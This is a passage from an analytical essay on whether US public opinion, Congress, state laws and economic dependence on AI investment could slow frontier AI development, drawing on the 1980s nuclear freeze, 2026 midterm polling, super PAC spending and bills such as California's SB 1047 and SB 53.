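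This explanation has some weaknesses. The survey measured opinions only once, so it cannot show that fear causes support. Jungherr and colleagues note that some people may rate AI as important, and so as both more risky and more useful. Trust in China was unrelated to support in all nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan, which is evidence against the idea that fear of China in particular makes people want military AI. People can also want the army to use today's AI without wanting companies to develop the next model faster.

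### The nuclear freeze

Americans have voted once before on whether to stop a dangerous race with a rival power. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal became a national campaign, and in June 1982 as many as a million people gathered in New York to support disarmament.

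The nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons, in a way that each could check. Wisconsin voters approved a freeze resolution by about three to one in September 1982. That November, eight more states approved one and Arizona rejected one. California's passed by only about 52% to 48%, after President Reagan's administration campaigned against it. Overall, about 60% of votes on the question were in favor. The resolutions had no legal force. California's told the governor to write to the president, urging him to propose a freeze to the Soviet Union.

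American support for a nuclear freeze depended on what the Soviet Union would do. In a New York Times/CBS News poll in May 1982, 72% of Americans favoured a freeze, but most opposed it if it would leave the Soviet Union with greater nuclear strength or if either side could cheat without getting caught. Polls usually found only minority support for the United States freezing alone.

People were more willing to take a small step first. In 1984 the public opinion researchers Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reported in *Foreign Affairs* that about six in ten Americans would support a six-month American nuclear freeze to see whether the Soviets followed, even if the Soviets might take advantage. A short pause limits what a country can lose and lets the rival show its intentions. In the situation that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, a short pause could be enough to move both countries from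 racing to pausing.

Congress was less decisive than the voters. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes. After the state votes and the midterm elections, the House passed one in May 1983, by 278 to 149. It added a clause that would cancel the freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on reductions within a reasonable time. Later that month the House voted to fund tests of the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. A politician could therefore support a mutual freeze and also vote for new weapons, on the grounds that the Soviet Union had not yet agreed to stop.

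Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze throughout. In March 1983 he called it "a very dangerous fraud", arguing that it would preserve Soviet advantages and remove any reason for Moscow to negotiate. Walter Mondale, his opponent in the 1984 election, supported the freeze, and large majorities still favoured it in polls, but Reagan won 49 states. Most voters cared more about the economy, which was growing quickly, and by then Reagan was also promising arms talks. Someone who wanted both countries to freeze their arsenals could reasonably think Reagan would get a better deal from the Soviets than Mondale.

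Historians disagree about what the campaign achieved. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), credits the worldwide protest movement with pushing Reagan towards negotiation, and Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), also argues that public pressure helped. Frances FitzGerald, in *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000), links the movement to Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space, which let him answer the fear of nuclear war without accepting a freeze. Others credit Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons, the strain of the arms race on the Soviet economy, or Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) traces the change in Reagan's policy to his alarm at how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to war in 1983.

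The United States and the Soviet Union never jointly froze their nuclear arsenals. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and larger reductions followed after 1990. If Wittner and Knopf are right, the public made the US government more willing to negotiate, but an agreement also required new leadership in Moscow. Similarly, an American majority for a mutual slowdown in AI could lead Washington to negotiate but have no effect on the pace of development until Beijing agreed.

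AI is harder to restrain than nuclear weapons in some ways. Satellites could count missile silos, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data center. Few voters stood to earn or save money from another warhead, while many expect AI to bring new medicines or raise the value of their pensions. On the other hand, the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal arsenals, and each feared that a freeze would lock in the other's strengths. A country with a clear lead in AI has more room to slow down first.

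### How Trump has used the China argument

In September 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies asked for a slower pace, Trump said that all the United States needed was a smart president, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reported that, in a phone call played on stage at a technology conference that month, he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and said critics were playing into the hands of people who didn't want AI to succeed, possibly including China. This turns the security argument against advocates of caution, whom voters might otherwise trust.

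He softened his position after the Republicans lost heavily in the November midterms. In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on 8 November, he said he didn't "mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on them, but rejected any rules that left the country in "a deep second position". He argued that China would get the technology if the United States didn't, and that China had no guardrails. But China has had binding rules for public chatbots and image generators since 2023, though they mainly control what the systems may produce and do little to limit training.

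Trump's condition is very open to interpretation. Hardly any safety test would put the United States in a distant second place, but an American ban on larger training runs eventually might. The president also decides whether a rule would have that effect, and he has better information about Chinese AI than voters do. Reagan had the same advantage in 1983 when he told Americans that a nuclear freeze would favour the Soviet Union.

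### What the US–China talks could change

Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence (his preferred name for AI) "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). If he was right about China, neither government was asking the other to slow down, so neither could find out whether the other would agree. Two countries could keep racing for that reason alone, even if both would prefer a joint pause.

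At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and to create a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

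Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement addresses the use of military AI that people in all nine countries liked least, weapons that kill without human involvement. It restricts how armies use AI but not how fast companies improve it.

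Trump told other leaders at a summit that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but mainly to spread open-source AI to developing countries, which would not slow the frontier either. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

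Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their technological lead. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports him, since a developer that is further ahead can take more precautions. But the lead makes the world safer only if the leader gives up some of it by moving more slowly than it could. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider gap means that the United States loses less by pausing, but China is more tempted to keep racing. American officials might therefore have to offer China something such as access to chips in exchange for slowing down.

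Sharing test results could help each government believe that the other takes the danger seriously, but it would also reveal how capable each country's AI systems are, which raises the chance of disaster in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model. However, they point out that rivals who hide everything find it harder to reach an agreement.

An agreement to slow training would also need checks on compliance, as the freeze campaign recognised. Each country would have to let the other, or an international body, monitor its largest data centers. Voters who refuse to slow down unless China does may dislike this monitoring. Fathom's respondents, for example, became less willing to support international cooperation on a slowdown once it meant giving up some American control.

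## How votes become laws, and what the laws do to the pace

The third premise is that institutions turn what the public wants into binding decisions. A majority for slower AI has no effect on the companies until officials act on it. The United States had a test of this on 3 November 2026, when Democrats took both houses of Congress from the party of a president who had refused to slow AI down. Whether AI influenced the result much depends on its salience, which is how much the issue affects people's votes, regardless of which side they take.

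### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Two polls seem to conflict. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In an October poll by The New York Times and Siena, under 1% considered them the most important issue, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. That is at most about 35 of the 3,494 voters polled.

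The questions measured different things because NBC had respondents rate each issue separately and let them call any number crucial, while Siena had them name one. A voter whose decision was 40% about the economy, 25% about health care, 20% about corruption and 15% about AI could truthfully tell NBC that AI was a major factor and tell Siena that the economy mattered most. If every voter were like her, NBC would report that 100% considered AI a major factor, and Siena would report that none named it as the most important issue.

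Voters can rate many issues as highly important at once. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), eight of the 16 issues were each very important to more than half of registered voters, so a rating above 50% does not make an issue decisive. Only 23% of NBC's respondents chose "crucial", while another 33% chose "major", according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

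AI ranked low among voters' priorities in polls before the election. In the Pew Research Center survey, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, placing it 11th, compared with 84% for the economy. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, health care and the war with Iran ranked highest. AI and data centers ranked tenth of Gallup's 11 issues, ahead of only climate change, according to the Cato Institute. AP-NORC found that about four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, compared with eight in ten for lowering the cost of living, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*.

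A poll's list of issues can also leave AI out. In CNN's exit poll, voters' top concerns were the economy (39%), democracy (32%), immigration (14%), health care (8%), foreign policy (4%) and crime (3%), according to Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). Those shares add up to 100%, so respondents probably couldn't choose AI. Siena's result is better evidence that few would have chosen it.

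NBC's question has a different weakness because it asked about AI and data centers together. Someone worried about a data center planned nearby and someone worried about human extinction could both call the subject crucial, though the first person may have no opinion about training runs.

It is harder to tell whether AI changed anyone's vote. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, people who opposed local data centers preferred the Democratic House candidate to the Republican by 48% to 25%. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that the link held after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey can't show which came first, and people who already planned to vote Democratic may have picked up the position from candidates they liked. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)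 reported that most Republicans also opposed having a data center nearby and mostly voted Republican anyway. An economist at the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. The polls give that claim little support, and PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) described most voters as exhausted and exasperated by the president.

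An issue that few voters care much about can still hurt a politician. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators worry about opinions voters might come to hold strongly if an opponent raised the subject at the next election. That would explain why Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, first promised to make his state the center of AI development and then said the state would stop issuing data center permits. He lost to a Democrat who called this a pause in name only.

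AI may also be becoming a partisan issue. In a Pew survey, 54% of people who supported Democratic candidates said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who supported Republicans. In the Siena poll, 48% of likely voters thought Democrats would handle AI better, while 37% thought Republicans would, according to JNS's *Trump approval hits record low as Democrats gain edge ahead of midterms*. That gives Democrats a reason to act, but it could make it harder to win Republican votes for their bills.

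### When public opinion changes policy

Political scientists have measured how often American policy follows majority opinion across all kinds of issues. For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific change in national policy. They estimated what share of middle-income people and what share of affluent people (those richer than 90% of the population) favoured each change. They also recorded which powerful interest groups took a side, and whether the government made the change within four years.

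Middle-income support predicted policy well on its own, but it almost stopped mattering when Gilens and Page also accounted for the influence of affluent people and interest groups. On the same scale, the influence of middle-income people was 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page also found that the American system favours leaving things as they are. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. Slowing AI would require a policy change, and in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll only 55% thought a slowdown would be good.

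Critics dispute how much the public loses out. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reexamined the same data and found that the majorities of middle-income and affluent people disagreed on only 185 of the questions. In those cases the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that when two groups agree so often, the original method could easily miss average citizens' influence even if they had plenty. Gilens and Page reply that if the public gets what it wants only when richer people want it too, it is lucky but has little power. On either reading, a slowdown becomes much more likely if affluent Americans favour it. Jones's model gives them a reason to, since with γ at 2 a richer person should accept less risk of extinction. But they also own most of the shares, which gives them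 a reason to oppose it.

Public attention may decide which reading fits a particular issue. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) examines how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Few voters followed the subject, so legislators relied on business for expertise and could defer to it without political harm. Executive pay was different, because the public was angry about it and politicians could gain votes by defying managers. Culpepper concluded that business gets its way on issues few voters follow, but can lose when the public is paying attention.

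Two Californian cases show both halves of that conclusion. In 2018 a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, collected more than 600,000 signatures for a ballot measure on data privacy. The technology industry opposed the measure, but the legislature passed a privacy law within about a week in return for Mactaggart withdrawing it. Companies preferred a law that legislators could amend to one passed by voters. Two years later Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted them from treating their drivers as employees. They warned of higher fares and longer waits, and about 59% of voters sided with them. Business can therefore win even on an issue that gets a lot of public attention, especially when customers fear losing something they use.

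AI drew wide public attention in 2026, but few voters follow arguments over the clauses that determine the pace of its development, such as whether a safety test must come before a model's release or before a company's own researchers start using it. Public anger can force a legislature to pass a law while industry shapes the clauses that matter most.

### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards,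 and Anthropic is one of its main backers. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit, compiled when two of the races were undecided.

| Network | Spending | Candidates for Congress it backed | Won | Share that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 | 85% |
| Public First | over $63 million | 17 | 10 | 59% |

The totals are uncertain. Tech Influence Watch, an independent tracker, counted $79 million in AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races, compared with the $117 million in the table. Part of the gap may be spending on other contests, such as Florida's race for governor, where Leading the Future spent at least $2 million.

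Leading the Future's higher share of wins is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave to many candidates who were likely to win anyway. Suppose 40 of its 48 candidates were in safe seats, each with a 97% chance of winning, and the other eight had even chances. About 43 of the 48, or 89%, would win even if the money changed no votes. WIRED reported that most of the network's general-election money went to safe seats. In the closest races, most Republicans who had help from either network lost, according to Fortune's tally.

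Leading the Future spent the most in the general election, between $4 million and $5 million, on one of its losing candidates, Darline Graham, the Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that normally votes Republican.

Leading the Future's clearest success was the defeat of Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier AI, in the June Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. Its win rate does not include this race because it was opposing a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, close to a quarter of Public First's total. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Bores's defeat could still have frightened other legislators who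 were thinking of writing such a law.

The industry also lost allies over it. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future's super PAC, said he would not give again. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Money can buy access to officials even when it doesn't decide an election. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group said the attendees were donors, senior officials were more than three times as likely to meet them. Access is most useful to people who want to stop a law, because a bill can fail at many points. But supporting a politician doesn't guarantee that they will do what donors want. Byron Donalds, the Florida candidate whom Leading the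 Future had supported, won and then backed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

Public First's victories are weak evidence of a coming slowdown for a different reason. The new members of Congress it backed include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, which mainly concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The network campaigned for stricter regulation, but NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. Voters in these races mostly chose between more and less oversight, and no major network campaigned to slow frontier development.

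### Sixty senators and one president

The median voter's choice between fast and slow AI would win a straight vote, but it can fail in Congress. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and a president's veto stands unless two-thirds of each house votes to override it. Democrats held 47 Senate seats before the election, so they would have needed to gain 13 to reach 60 without Republican help. Forecasters expected them to gain three to five. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told supporters of regulation that they would need a broad coalition.

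Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) models how these rules affect a majority. Suppose we rank senators by how long they want a law to delay the frontier, from longest to shortest, and the 50th wants six months, the 60th four and the 67th one. Each prefers the outcome closest to their own wish, so a senator who wants one month would accept any delay of up to two months over none.

If the president would sign a delay, the Senate could pass the six months that the middle senator wants, because the 60th senator would accept up to eight. If the president vetoes every delay, supporters need 67 votes, and the same Senate could pass at most two months, because the 67th senator would accept no more. If the 67th senator wanted no delay, a veto would block any delay.

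Trump has softened his position a little since the election. Congress can put more pressure on him by holding hearings or by attaching AI rules to a bill he needs, such as the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode the veto. But attaching AI rules only works if members of both parties want them enough to risk the rest of the bill.

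A president who wanted a slower pace would need Congress much less. The administration has already used export controls to keep finished models off the market, without any new law on frontier AI. The 2028 presidential election may therefore matter more to the pace of AI than the midterms did. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator whom commentators mention as a candidate, accused technology executives in his Georgia victory speech of building bunkers while they warn that their own product could cause human extinction.

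The obstacles that make it hard to pass a restriction also make it hard to repeal one. A legal limit on training runs would survive a shift in public opinion unless its opponents could win 60 Senate votes and the president's support.

### The fight over state laws

With Congress stuck, states have passed most of the rules. Much of the industry wants *preemption*, a national law that would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, since only Congress or a court can do that.

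The administration has also used persuasion. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, and considered it unfixable. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and protecting children, and it would have shielded employees who reported dangers. It did not pass. The letter had no legal force, but most of Utah's legislators belong to the president's party. The White House opposed HB 286 even though it was a disclosure bill that would hardly have delayed a training run.

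The Cato Institute argues that a safety law from one state can become national policy in practice, because a developer can't easily build a separate model for California. Cato objects to this effect, but people who want slower AI could use it. In 2018, California voters approved a ballot measure that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever farmers raised them. The Supreme Court upheld it in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). A state might similarly ban the sale of models trained without specified precautions. Courts could still strike down such a law on other grounds, and a federal preemption law would block it.

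No state has attempted this, so preempting today's laws would barely change the pace of AI. But preemption would also prevent states from passing stricter laws, so its effect would depend on the national standard that came with it. Supporters of regulation might accept a single national standard if it required tests before training, since that would slow the frontier more than fifty state disclosure laws.

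### Reading the laws for delay

California's SB 1047, which Wiener also wrote, came closest to regulating training. The legislature passed it in 2024. Before starting to train a very large model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it, arguing that it focused on the size of models and ignored how people would use them.

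California's present law, SB 53, followed in 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Internal use is where AI would speed up its own development, but the state has no power to halt that work. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than one day's revenue for the smallest company these duties cover.

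SB 53 does require a company to follow its own framework. If a developer wrote that it would stop training when a model reached a certain level of danger, and then kept training, California could fine it. The company can avoid the fine by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest clause before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it that December only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law. It now requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027, more than a year after she signed it, which is enough time for two generations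 of models if each takes six months.

Illinois requires outside audits as well as disclosure. A company that expects an auditor to find it broke its own safety rules might take more time over its next model. But the audit checks only whether the company followed its own rules, so a company with undemanding rules can pass while moving as fast as it likes.

| Law or bill | Status | Main requirement | Effect on a training run |
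|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | vetoed | safety plan and shutdown ability before training | could have delayed the start |
| California SB 53 (2025) | in force | published frameworks, reports on models and incidents | none, unless the company's own framework promises a pause |
| New York RAISE Act | from January 2027 | much the same, with faster incident reports | none |
| Illinois frontier law | passed | disclosure and outside audits | none directly |
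| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | bill in Congress | federal evaluation before release | indirect, through delayed sales |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | bill in Congress | pause on advanced development, permanent ban on superintelligence | stops it |

The pattern in California and New York fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics. Legislators in both Democratic states passed rules that could have kept a model off the market and, in the case of SB 1047, delayed its training. The governors then vetoed or removed those rules and signed the disclosure requirements, which companies found easier to accept. Voters had little part in either decision. Another explanation, covered in the next section, is fear of losing the industry.

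The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than any state law in force. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers of the largest models would have to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and a company that released one without doing so would pay at least $1 million a day. Because the bill defines deployment as giving people outside the company access, a developer could use a new model to help build the next one while waiting for the test results.

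The same clause matters in the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, two other federal proposals. If the power to switch off a model covers only models on the market, it protects the public from a dangerous product and leaves research alone. It could slow the frontier if it covers models in training or in use inside the company. Officials would then need to know what was happening there, and none of the state laws puts an inspector inside a company.

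Only the bill from Sanders and Casar would stop training directly. Most voters in the Data for Progress poll supported it, though they might have preferred mandatory standards if the pollster had offered them. The bill is the least likely to get 60 votes in the Senate. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced, and Trump will be able to veto bills until January 2029.

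## How dependence on AI investment affects governments' willingness to slow it

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Some of them had lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI had warned that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. But a governor has reasons to hesitate even without lobbying. California's budget relies heavily on income tax from high earners, many of whom are paid partly in technology shares, and voters tend to blame whoever is in office when jobs disappear.

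Political scientists call governments' reliance on private investment the structural dependence of the state on capital. If this dependence is strong, campaign money matters less than it seems to, because officials would protect AI investment even without donations.

### Why officials protect investment unasked

A government can forbid companies to do certain things, but it can't make them invest or hire, so it has to give companies a reason to. If a reform removes that reason, companies invest less, unemployment rises and the government loses votes. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, described this mechanism in "The Market as Prison" (1982). Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates it with a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight.

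Dependence on AI investment can discourage governments from regulating AI even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a company expects a 12% annual return from a new data center and could earn 9% elsewhere. If a new rule lowers the expected return to 8%, the company cancels the data center and the builders lose their work. Officials can see this coming, so they may abandon the rule before proposing it. This pressure is hard to measure because much of its effect is on rules that governments never propose.

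In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, Swank (1992) looked for evidence of this dependence in 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984. Low business investment was associated with cuts in corporate taxes, and the cuts were larger during economic crises. This fits Lindblom's account, although governments may also cut taxes in a slump because voters ask them to. Tax rates are also easier to adjust than safety rules, so the finding may not extend to AI safety regulation.

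### When the constraint loosens

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to test the argument that reliance on private investment constrains governments, and concluded that it was only partly right. In their model, once a government has the right taxes and transfers in place, owners will keep investing under almost any division of income between themselves and workers. But a policy that would not reduce investment once in force can reduce it while owners are expecting it.

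A tax on what owners pay themselves can take a large part of their income without weakening their reason to invest, but expecting such a tax can stop them from investing. Suppose an investment of 100 returns 110 a year later, and the government takes 40% of whatever owners pay themselves but nothing from what they reinvest. An owner who takes out 100 today keeps 60. If she invests it and takes out 110 next year, she keeps 66, which is still 10% more. Now suppose the tax starts next year. She can take out 100 today and keep all of it, or invest it and keep 66, so she stops investing until the tax begins.

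Dependence on AI investment therefore constrains governments less when a policy is already in force and does not reduce the return on new investment. A tax on AI profits designed like the one above could meet both conditions. A limit on frontier training cannot fully meet the second, because frontier training is one of the things companies are investing for, but it would come closer if it let them keep selling their existing models.

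Anticipating restrictions could also speed up the frontier. A company that expects a ban on large training runs in a year may put off building a data center it planned to use for 20 years, but hurry to finish a training run before then. In the autumn of 2026, American companies similarly rushed to import polysilicon products, some of them for powering data centers, before a 15% tariff took effect on 4 December, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). A moratorium that Congress debated for two years could give developers the same incentive to rush.

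### How much of the economy depends on AI

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion, and thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027 unless the industry slows down significantly.

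How much AI investment contributes to economic growth is disputed. The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment had recently added about 1.3 percentage points to growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). But he did not subtract imports, as the financial blog Freedom Bunker noted in *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026).

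Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. If a company spends $100 on a data center, including $60 on imported chips and servers, investment rises by $100 but GDP rises by only $40. Slok counted AI investment without subtracting imports. Analysts at Euler estimated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth in the third quarter, Kommersant reported. AI's net effect probably lies between the two figures. Oxford Economics forecast at the beginning of 2026 that AI investment would add 0.4 points.

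Growth also depends on how fast spending rises, not how high it is. If the four companies spent $730 billion in both 2026 and 2027, they would employ about as many builders as before, but their investment would stop adding to growth. An official watching the growth figures would see a slowdown even though spending had not fallen. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, already expects the boost from AI investment to fade through 2027 even without a new law, according to Freedom Bunker.

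Some of the money invested in AI would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reported that home building fell at a 3.3% rate as data centers crowded it out. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, noted that businesses in parts of the country couldn't find construction workers and that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, were rising at 13.1% a year. If companies built fewer data centers, some of the electricians working on them would wire houses instead.

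Households also depend on AI through the shares they own. Axios' figure of a third of American wealth in AI-dependent stocks seems too high unless it covers all shares. In that case, the 40% of shares that depend on AI make up about 13% of household wealth. The richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of American shares, according to the Federal Reserve, but other people still feel the effect because the rich spend part of their gains. The Standard reported in *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) that higher-income households drove most of that quarter's growth in consumer spending. Baker calculated that total wages had risen by only 0.6% in a year after inflation.

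### How states bid against each other

States compete for data centers mainly through tax breaks, and more than 30 exempt the equipment inside from sales tax. Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies, found in *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025) that at least ten states were losing more than $100 million a year this way. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, gave up $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The Virginia legislature's audit commission estimated in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that the industry supported 74,000 jobs there, most of them during construction.

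Suppose a data center is worth 100 to either of two states, and the developer chooses whichever offers the bigger tax break. If neither offers one, each has an even chance of getting the project, for an expected gain of 50. If one state offers a break of 10, it gets the project and gains 90. The other state then offers 20, and the bidding can continue until the tax break costs nearly as much as the data center is worth, which leaves both states worse off than if neither had bid.

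A governor may fear that a strict safety law, like a high tax, will send projects to a neighboring state, but whether it does depends on what the law covers. SB 1047 would have applied to developers that did business in California regardless of where they trained their models, so a company that built in Texas would still have been covered unless it gave up its Californian customers. Newsom's worry about losing the industry was more reasonable if he thought the law would make California less attractive to founders and engineers, who don't choose where to work on legal grounds alone.

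### What a one-year halt in training would stop

If Congress imposed a one-year ban only on training runs meant to surpass the best existing model, developers would have to stop pretraining new models and much of the related reinforcement learning and experimentation. They could still run ChatGPT and Claude, adapt existing models for customers and build data centers.

Much of the spending serves those customers, and Amazon says most of its spending is for its cloud business. In the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion and Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google says it has more demand for its data centers than it can meet, so chips that a halt freed from training could go to waiting customers. Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence by each company's executives when they presented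 their results, and found none at Amazon or Google.

However, the cloud figures include rent that frontier developers pay for the computers they train on, and the big companies don't publish how much they spend on training. The proportions are very different at a developer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research and training and about $2 billion on serving users. Sales have grown a lot since then, but a halt would still hurt OpenAI more than Amazon.

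The table shows how much output the United States might lose in a year under different assumptions. The estimates assume that the four companies' spending is $730 billion, that 60% of any cancelled spending would have gone on imports, and that annual US output is $32 trillion.

| Share of spending that companies cancel | Spending lost | US output lost | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $73 billion | $29 billion | 0.1% |
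| 30% | $219 billion | $88 billion | 0.3% |
| 60% | $438 billion | $175 billion | 0.5% |

These figures are upper limits on the direct losses from the four companies, because some of their data centers are abroad and some of the workers would find other jobs. They leave out other big spenders, such as Oracle and SpaceX, and any spending that laid-off workers would cut.

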